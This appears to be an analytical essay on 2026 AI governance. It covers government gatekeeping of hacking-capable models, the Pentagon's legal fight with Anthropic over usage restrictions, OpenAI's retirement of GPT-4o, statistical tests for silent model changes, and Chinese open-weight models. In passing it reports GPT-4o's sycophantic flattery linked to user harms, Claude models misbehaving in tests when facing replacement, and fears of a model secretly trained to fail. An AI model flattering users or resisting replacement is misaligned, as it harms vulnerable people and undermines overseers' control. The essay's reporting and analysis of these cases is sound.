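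If CNBC's sources are right, "de facto licensing" fairly describes how Anthropic and OpenAI now release their strongest hacking models to partners. It is an exaggeration for developers whose models are well below the threshold. But the threshold is secret, so a developer near it can only find out which side it is on by asking the government.

### Officials or companies

There is a good case for giving the government some part in the choice. Several of the first Glasswing partners Anthropic picked were its own suppliers and distributors, and no voter or court had any say. Officials know more than a developer does about which foreign hackers are active and which utilities they are trying to break into. They can also weigh the needs of organisations that would never be good customers, such as rural hospitals, which CISA has a written instruction to consider. If a model can break into banks and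 power stations, the decision about who may use it affects people who have no contract with the developer, and governments usually make such decisions.

That case depends on the public being able to find out what the government decided and to object. Lori Trahan, a congresswoman who co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Under the June order, the NSA, an intelligence agency, uses a secret test to decide which models are covered. The government has not published a criterion for its choices, whereas people who dislike Anthropic's choices can at least read its stated criterion and argue with it.

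Secrecy also helps companies that are already large. A developer that has read the framework can schedule its tests and launch around the review, while a smaller rival has to guess. Open-weight developers face another problem because the framework assumes a staged release, first to officials, then to partners and then perhaps to everyone. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot hold anything back for a later stage, so early access for officials could only delay the whole release. Stan reports that most of these developers did not see the framework in advance, so they had little chance to point this out.

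Early access also gives users an advantage over their competitors. A security firm with early access to a model may find flaws that a rival's tools miss. A firm that Anthropic turned down could try OpenAI, but a government refusal might exclude it from early access to both companies' models.

Officials could also use the choice of partners to reward friends and punish critics. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June. None of this proves that officials have chosen partners for political reasons. But the list and the criteria are unpublished, so if a company was left out for a good reason, neither it nor anyone else can confirm that.

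The government has sound reasons to keep part of the system secret. If the NSA published its test questions, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which kinds of attack worry the agency most. Attackers might use a list of partners to identify the companies with the weakest defences or the most useful accounts. These reasons justify withholding the tests and perhaps the names, but not the criteria for becoming a partner, the deadline for a decision or the way to appeal against one. Governments publish the rules for granting security clearances without publishing what each investigation finds.

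### What a law could settle

Congress could require all of this by statute. The FRONTIER Act, as Nolan describes it, would put oversight of frontier models in a civilian-led federal framework. A law could also require the agency to publish its criteria, give written reasons and meet deadlines, and could let a rejected company go to court. It would also bind the next administration, whereas a president can revoke an executive order at any time, as Trump did with his predecessor's AI order. Developers would benefit too, because a company that had passed a review set out in law would have a firmer assurance than Anthropic had in June.

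Other objections would remain. Courts tend to defer to the government when the evidence is classified, so a company with the right to appeal could still lose without learning why. A civilian agency would probably have to hire its experts from the developers it supervised, or still rely on the NSA's tests. Anthropic expected its lead with Mythos to last a year at most, so if a contested application took six months, the applicant might get access to a model that no longer gave it a head start.

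A statute can also make favouritism more effective. Officials now depend on developers' cooperation, backed by a doubtful reading of export law, whereas a statute would give them an undisputed power to refuse access. Whether that is an improvement depends on how tightly the law defines the grounds for refusal, and Congress would have to define them for abilities that nobody has measured yet. Foreign users would gain the least, because a British bank or a French hospital seeking early access to an American model has no representative in Congress. The main benefit of published rules for such users would be learning in advance that they did not qualify.

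## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over a supplier's control of its model

The American government also buys frontier models, and as with any other customer, the supplier may limit how it uses them. Early in 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping two restrictions, which barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself could pick a target and launch the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, which let him shut the company out of military work. A federal court in California has overturned one designation, and an appeals court in Washington has upheld the other.

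### How the contract talks failed

Judge Rita Lin set out the history of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had its own versions, called Claude Gov. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its public ones. They permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, for example, but always ruled out the two uses that later caused the dispute.

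In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped all but two, which Dario Amodei defended in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into all its AI contracts.

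Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Claude essential to national security and compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

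The next day, President Trump said in a social media post that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March, and the department then gave its units 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract that "we are very close here."

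### Two laws with similar wording

The laws that Hegseth used differ in a few words, and those words decided much of the litigation.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The defence authorisation act for 2011 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions to, extract data from, or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product |
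| Court that reviewed the designation | The federal district court in northern California | The D.C. Circuit, which has sole jurisdiction |
| Result | Overturned on 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic filed challenges in both courts on 9 March. Lin suspended Trump's and Hegseth's measures on 26 March while she considered the case. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military gets its AI during an active conflict.

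In August, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. In his announcement, Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance". Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the government's entire rationale, that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had worked under the same restrictions for two years without recording any supply-chain concern. Lin also found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage by Anthropic, since they had been close to a deal with the company and the government later talked to it about using Mythos.

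Lin also found that the older law deals with covert acts by an adversary, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She found that Hegseth never explained why milder measures would not work, and that the risk assessment came from Michael, who was also the negotiator, rather than from the intelligence official required by the department's rules. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and stressed that the department could choose whichever AI supplier it liked.

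### The appeals court's reasoning

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), joined by Judge Neomi Rao. He began with Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. On more than one occasion, these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The department also had reason to wonder whether Claude would work when needed, because a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation then under way.

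To apply the law to this conduct, Katsas took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. On these readings, a supplier can meet the definition without a bad motive. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

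The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments. It held that Hegseth did not have to examine every possible use of Claude by every contractor before choosing a "clean break". It found that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, because Anthropic responded afterwards and Hegseth rejected its response on 3 June. It also found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

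Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and that Congress was concerned with deliberate subversion through deception. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She added that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

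The words "any person" support the majority because they show that the supplier need not be a foreign enemy, but they do not settle what "manipulate" means. If it only means skilfully arranging or controlling a product, it covers every developer that trains a model and every software company that limits what its product can do. Suppliers' main remaining protection would then be the Secretary's own judgement about what national security requires. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to a narrower purpose.

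The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. But the courts disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it would not have taken these measures over the contract terms alone, while the appeals court majority found that the contract terms were the reason. Lin's account explains more of the evidence, particularly the language of the announcements and the email about a deal. However, she was judging a much broader set of measures, including Trump's order to all agencies and the ban on contractors' private business, which are harder to explain as a reaction to a contract clause.

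On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He notes that the full court has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

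Until then, the designation under the 2018 law stands. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise military contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Anthropic had told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026.

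### What a supplier can change in a classified system

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Anthropic could do that to its public service, and in June it shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours. But it hands Claude Gov over to the department or one of its main contractors, which then runs the model on military systems. The table compares the two arrangements, and its entries for Claude Gov are based on the evidence in the California order.

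| Means of control | Claude as a public service | Claude Gov on the department's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Anthropic can look for breaches and suspend an account | Anthropic cannot see how the department uses the model and has no technical way to enforce the terms |
| Safety filters | They can detect and block requests as they arrive | A monitor gives prompts risk scores, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
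| Training | Anthropic decides what it trains the model to refuse | The same, and the refusals come with the weights |
| Updates | Anthropic can replace the model when it chooses | Anthropic can offer a new model; the department and cloud companies test it before the department approves it |
| Remote access | Anthropic can alter the service or shut it down | None |

These facts about Claude Gov come from Anthropic's own staff, but the government, which runs the systems, did not dispute them in Lin's court and instead changed its argument. On 17 March, Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next statement, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates, and the government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern". It now feared that Anthropic might secretly train a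 future version to fail, which it called "model poisoning".

The department can partly protect itself by testing. Before it approves a model, it tries prompts that resemble the planned uses and compares the answers with those of earlier models and of people. The government gave Lin no evidence that this testing was inadequate. However, testers can only try the situations they think of, so a model that someone had trained to misbehave under one rare condition might pass. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model. Any supplier could hide something in its model's weights, which justifies testing every supplier's models carefully. To exclude only Anthropic, the department needed a particular reason to distrust it, and Lin found nothing beyond the company's questions and public criticism.

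The appeals court's argument applies even without sabotage, because Anthropic could openly train its next version to refuse more military tasks. The department could keep the version it had, but Katsas answered that it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber." He was right that this gives the supplier real control. A copy that nobody can switch off protects the department against a sudden loss of service, but it falls further behind the frontier every month, and only the supplier can provide the next version.

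There is little evidence that Anthropic had used any of this power against the military. The refusals discussed in the California case happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The disputed operation was apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny describes press reports that Anthropic raised concerns with the software company Palantir about the part Anthropic's technology had played. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei had told the department before the ban that he did not object to the use, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to prevent it.

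Michael gave a better example, from a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that if the department needed an exception to one of the two restrictions, it would have to call the company in real time to ask. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but a commander in the middle of an attack would have to wait for the company's permission.

### Should a supplier be able to say no?

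Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the appeals court, gives a calmer version of the argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier the military cannot do without keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. A company could also judge wrongly and refuse a use that would save lives.

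The case for Anthropic is that if the law has not kept up with AI, "lawful" uses may include a great deal of surveillance that most people would object to. The department's lawyers would usually decide what the clause allowed, often in secret. A supplier's refusal is then one of the few checks from outside the government, and it matters more if AI takes over work that officials and soldiers could have refused to do. Employees of OpenAI and Google, 149 former judges and a group of retired senior officers were among those who filed briefs supporting Anthropic, although a person can oppose the designation without wanting companies to set limits for the military.

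Anthropic's refusal was a weaker check on the government than either side made it sound. The company could not see what the department did with Claude, so its restrictions depended on officials keeping their word. The department could also buy from competitors, so Anthropic could not stop the government from using AI for surveillance or weapons unless they refused too. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, and Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater".

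The competitors now have more reason to accept the department's terms. Before March, a supplier that refused them could lose a contract. Under the appeals court's ruling, it also risks a designation that drives away other customers. CCIA argues that this turns a law against foreign spying into a means of coercing American suppliers. The government has a legitimate concern that a supplier might interfere with a model the military already relies on, but addressing it does not require such a broad power. The government could insist on a copy that the supplier cannot access, as it already had with Claude Gov, and let companies refuse the next contract without further penalty.

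Congress could settle the underlying question by passing laws on when the military may use AI to watch Americans or select targets. Those laws would bind the department whichever model it bought, so a company would no longer have to write such limits into its contracts. Neither court ruled on whether these uses would be legal.

### Ways to depend less on one supplier

The department's simplest option was to stop buying Claude. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier, and Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules would have been enough. The government replied that those rules would not cover Claude in its contractors' products. Lin pointed out that regulations already restrict the use of excluded subcontractors, and that Michael's memo had not mentioned this problem.

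With several approved suppliers, the department could switch when one of them refused a use or went out of business. But it would have to vet, test and connect each model separately, and Anthropic's clearance alone took 18 months. Contractors would also have to rebuild products around a second model. Having several suppliers also doesn't help much when one has an ability the others lack. In April, while Lin's suspension was in force, the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, weeks after Hegseth had declared Anthropic a security risk.

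The department could go further and buy lasting rights to a model's weights, including the right to retrain them. It could then keep using the model after a dispute with the developer and remove refusals it did not want. Developers would charge heavily for this, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model. The department would also need engineers who could retrain a frontier model, and within a year or so it would probably want a newer model.

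Open-weight models would give the Pentagon the same freedom without any negotiation. They would also remove the check that Anthropic tried to provide, because their developers could not stop the military from using them as it liked. At present, they would be much less capable, since the best downloadable models are well behind the leading hosted ones. Those models also come from China, a rival, so the department would have to search their weights for the kind of hidden behaviour it claimed to fear from Anthropic.

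Using the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth threatened, would have preserved access to Claude, at least for a while. The government might be able to force a company to hand over an existing model without restrictions. Forcing it to build a good successor would be harder, because the researchers who train the models can resign.

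## GPT-4o and the ways a provider changes or withdraws a model in use

The Pentagon had its own copy of Claude, which Anthropic could not alter or switch off from outside. Ordinary customers have no copy, so their provider can replace or withdraw the model they use. The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, restored it within days after protests, and removed it again in February 2026. Developers can still use it through OpenAI's API until 14 January 2027.

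### Removed, restored, retired

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it withdrew eight older models from ChatGPT the same day. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that there was no notice period. Once an account received GPT-5, it lost access to the older models, and conversations begun with GPT-4o continued with GPT-5. OpenAI wanted to spare people the choice between confusingly named models, but many users cared about that choice. One Reddit user quoted by Willison relied on GPT-4o for creative work and role-play and did not need a model that was better at programming.

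Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave way on 8 August and promised to restore GPT-4o to subscribers on the $20-a-month Plus plan. Four days later he extended access to all paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. People with free accounts did not get it back. In October Altman said on a livestream that GPT-4o would stay available to paying adults, at least for now.

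On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February, though business and university customers could keep using it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of breaking its promise to give plenty of notice, and two weeks seems too short to meet that promise.

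OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users, while a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima said it could be hundreds of thousands. The percentage makes the model look less popular than it was, because OpenAI counted all ChatGPT users when only paying users could select GPT-4o, and they had to find it in a submenu for every new chat.

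### Who protested

Two studies looked at posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. One of them, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), examined 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, often as a friend or companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person who ran a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. Of the posts that described the change as forced on users, 52% talked about rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language, but the first group contained only 31 posts.

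Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the way it replied, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. The most frequent demand was for OpenAI to explain its decisions and take responsibility for them, which was slightly more common than the demand for the model.

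Both studies describe campaigners, so neither can show what a typical GPT-4o user thought. In Lai's sample, 381 accounts wrote all the posts. Many users complained that the newer models were colder, but the posts don't establish that they were. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) set out to measure this across several generations of GPT models and attributed the difference to something other than empathy.

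Wu's method also depended on OpenAI, because Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller model than GPT-4o. OpenAI will shut down both models on the same day in January, after which no one will be able to repeat the sorting with the same model.

### Why OpenAI retired it

OpenAI said publicly that most people had moved to GPT-5.2, that it had made the newer models warmer and more adjustable, and that dropping old models let it concentrate on the ones most people use. The Journal reported that officials also said in internal meetings that they found it hard to contain the harm GPT-4o could do.

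That concern went back to April 2025, when an update made the model so flattering that users began asking it questions designed to draw out praise. When one user asked whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, it replied that he might be closer to that than he realised. OpenAI restored the March version, which still flattered people. The company had trained updates to the model on millions of comparisons in which users picked the answer they preferred. This training probably made the model both likeable and too ready to agree.

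By February 2026 a California judge had combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of delusions linked to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. This does not by itself show that GPT-4o was more harmful than its rivals, because it was the default in the most popular chatbot for well over a year and would appear in most cases regardless. Some users say it helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. Nobody has published the rates of harm and benefit needed to judge the model's overall effect.

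Safety was probably not the only reason, because OpenAI left GPT-4o in its API for another eleven months. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users rebuilt their companions through the API, though this takes more effort than opening ChatGPT. Cost may also have played a part, although OpenAI's announcement did not mention it. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. A model with few users is especially wasteful to run, because a provider needs many simultaneous requests to keep its chips busy.

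### Changes under the same name

A provider can also change a model while keeping its name, which is harder for users to notice than a withdrawal like GPT-4o's. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI altered the style of GPT-5.2 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API. It announced the change in its release notes, but a business that did not read them would have received different answers without knowing why.

A provider can also change which model a user gets by routing messages to a different one. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional subject, even if the user had picked a specific model. As a result, people who had campaigned for GPT-4o's return did not always get it, and the conversations affected were often the kind they valued it for.

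Without changing the weights, a provider can also rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions it places before each conversation) or adjust the filters, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 after the June shutdown. It can change usage limits too. OpenAI doubled the limits on GPT-5 after the August protests, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. In spring 2026, Anthropic removed its programming tool Claude Code from some paid accounts (Orosz, 2026).

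A forced move to a new model can raise a customer's bill even when the new model costs less per token. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna to customers using GPT-4o in the API. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that Luna has a lower price per token but by default reasons before it answers. The reasoning uses extra tokens, takes longer and can break older software.

Users often suspect unannounced changes. In April 2026 Fortune (2026) covered complaints that Claude had got worse and speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power. Such complaints don't prove that a model has changed, because people notice bad answers more once they expect them. But when Claude users made similar complaints in August 2025, a routing error was making some of their answers worse.

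### Cutting off a competitor or a country

A provider can also stop selling a model to a particular customer without changing the model itself. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a company that sells a programming tool, less than a week's notice that it was ending nearly all of its direct supply of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In its response, preserved in Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the full supply and could not find enough elsewhere in time. It removed the models from its free plan, except for users who brought their own Anthropic account, and cut the price of using Google's Gemini by a quarter.

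The press had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that this was the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and added that computing power was limited. The takeover fell through, Cognition bought Windsurf instead, and by 16 July paying Windsurf users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf's customers had lost access while the sale was still only a report, having done nothing except choose a tool whose owner might change, though few people would expect a company to supply its closest rival.

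In September 2025 Anthropic, which already refused to serve customers in China, began refusing any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in China or another country it does not serve. This excluded a Singapore software firm with a Chinese parent company, for example, even if all the firm's staff and customers were in Singapore. Anthropic acted without a government order, arguing that the Chinese state could compel such firms to share data and that the firms could use Claude's answers to train competing models.

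### Testing a model from outside

A customer who suspects a silent change can test for one by sending the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted version of the model, then comparing the sets of answers. A single pair of answers is not enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treated this as a standard statistical problem: do two samples come from the same distribution? It measured the distance between them with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Call the trusted version's distribution of answers *P* and the API's *Q*. Then

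MMD²(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x′* are answers drawn from *P*, *y* and *y′* are answers drawn from *Q*, and E means the average. The function *k*, called a kernel, measures how similar two answers are. The MMD is large if answers resemble each other more within each group than between the groups.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a colour, in one word", and *k* is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. The trusted version answers "blue" all five times, while the API answers "blue" once and "green" four times. Comparing each answer with all five in its own group, including itself, gives an average similarity of 25/25 = 1 for the trusted version and 17/25 = 0.68 for the API. Comparing answers across the two groups gives 5/25 = 0.2. The estimate of MMD² is 1 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.2 = 1.28.

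To find out whether 1.28 is surprisingly large, the tester shuffles the labels that show which set each answer came from. If both sets came from the same model, these labels would not matter. There are 252 ways to divide these six blues and four greens into two groups of five.

| "Blue" answers in the two groups | MMD² | Number of ways |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0 | 120 |
| 4 and 2 | 0.32 | 120 |
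| 5 and 1 | 1.28 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 252 divisions give a value at least as large as the one observed, so the p-value is 12/252, or about 0.048. If nothing had changed, a gap this wide would still appear about one time in twenty, so the evidence of a change is weak. A real test would use many prompts and more answers. It would also need a different kernel for longer answers, which are almost never identical. *Model Equality Testing* used one that counts the positions at which two texts have different characters or tokens.

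*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried the method on smaller models, compressed as a provider might do to save money. The test caught the compression less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, which is its false alarm rate. It could also find large differences between two unaltered copies of the same model, because hosts run them with different software. A low p-value therefore shows that the answers differ, but not that anyone changed the weights.

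A high p-value does not prove that the models are the same either. If the split had been four and two, the p-value would have been 0.52, but five answers from each side are too few to rule out a real change. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) describes tests that start by assuming the two distributions differ by more than a chosen margin, so a low p-value is evidence that they are close.

Other successors use more information. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the API and about 100 from a local copy, then uses the local copy's probabilities to rank the API's choice of words. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. *DiFR*'s own method uses a shared seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices. With the same seed, an honest provider's output should match the tester's almost word for word, but the provider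 has to cooperate. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to AI agents by recording which tool a model picks from a fixed list. It uses the same simple kernel as the colour example because two choices from a list are either identical or not.

All these tests need a trustworthy baseline. Testers can run their own copy of an open-weight model, but for GPT-4o they have only the answers they saved earlier, and few people think to save them. In October 2026, someone asked on OpenAI's developer forum whether anyone still had old outputs from a version of GPT-3.5.

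### Notice periods and fixed versions

OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, but reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance. It gave three months' notice that GPT-4o would be shut down in the API on 14 October 2026, and did not explain why the notice was so short. Developers complained on the forum, but OpenAI sets the notice rule itself and has not changed the shutdown date. The rule does not cover ChatGPT users, who got no notice in 2025 and 15 days in 2026.

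API customers can protect themselves against unannounced changes by choosing a dated version, called a snapshot, which the provider promises not to update. This works only if the provider makes a snapshot of the version they want. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to release a snapshot of the improved GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT. Wu found that it had not done so by August 2026, when the newest snapshot still dated from November 2024. The API had offered the later version under the name chatgpt-4o-latest, but OpenAI removed it on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. People who turned to the API after that got an older version of GPT-4o than the one they had used in ChatGPT.

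A snapshot also lasts only as long as the provider serves it. Customers who paid to fine-tune GPT-4o will lose their versions on the same day as the original. From 6 January, OpenAI will no longer let customers start new fine-tuning jobs for themselves. Some developers may be able to rent dedicated hardware for a retired model, but they have to negotiate that with OpenAI's sales staff.

### Keeping the weights or releasing them

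In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of those it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Storing weights is cheap compared with serving a model, and it would let Anthropic bring a model back. Anthropic cited the harm to users and researchers when a model is retired, and also a safety concern. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models had misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic hopes that retiring models more gently will make this less likely.

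The promise covers storage but gives users no right of access. Anthropic has gone further for one model, Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but still offers to paying subscribers and, on request, through the API. Anthropic says in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026) that it is not committing to do the same for every model.

Some GPT-4o users want OpenAI to publish the model's weights. On 7 October 2026 a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI do this for models it no longer develops. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) reports his argument that OpenAI could still keep its training data and methods secret, because users are like restaurant customers who want the dish and are not asking for the recipe. He also complained that OpenAI considers the model too outdated to serve but too valuable to give away. A week after his proposal,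 OpenAI announced the end of the remaining GPT-4o snapshots.

Publishing GPT-4o's weights would keep the model available at no cost to OpenAI, since other people would pay to run it. But it would make the safety problem worse. OpenAI could no longer direct a distressed user to a different model or withdraw GPT-4o if new evidence of harm appeared, and anyone could train away what caution it has. GPT-4o's technical abilities pose little danger now that much stronger models are free to download. But its critics worry about its effect on lonely or unwell people, which does not lessen as more capable models appear. As a middle course, OpenAI could let an outside archive or a few vetted hosts run the model under agreed safeguards, though users would then depend on those hosts instead of OpenAI.

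## Chinese open-weight models and copies that no provider can recall

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. Anyone with a copy can use it for as long as they have the hardware, whereas GPT-4o's users had to persuade OpenAI to keep that model running. An improved version of K3 followed in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

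The best open-weight models now come from China. They are close enough to the leading American models to be a real alternative for many customers. Most users still rent access to them, because the models have become very large.

### The models and who runs them

| Model | Developer | Total weights | Weights used per token | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Moonshot's own, with a condition for large hosts |
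| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | MIT, which allows almost any use |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | 1.02 trillion | 42 billion | MIT |

The first row comes from the model's download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, and the other two come from OraCore's *The Best Open-Source LLMs in 2026*. In July, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion weights, and promised to publish it, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is another close rival.

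K3 stores most of its weights in four bits each, so they take up about 1.4 terabytes. That is four times as much as the compressed DeepSeek-R1 and would fill more than two of the eight-chip servers in the earlier cost example. The download page lists a newer Dell server with Nvidia B300 chips as suitable, which few people will have at home.

Hosting companies do have such servers. On the day Moonshot published K3, seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price (Willison, 2026). The licence limits this hosting a little. If a company sells access to models and its group earns more than $20 million in any 12 months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Amazon, for example, would need such an agreement before adding K3 to its cloud.

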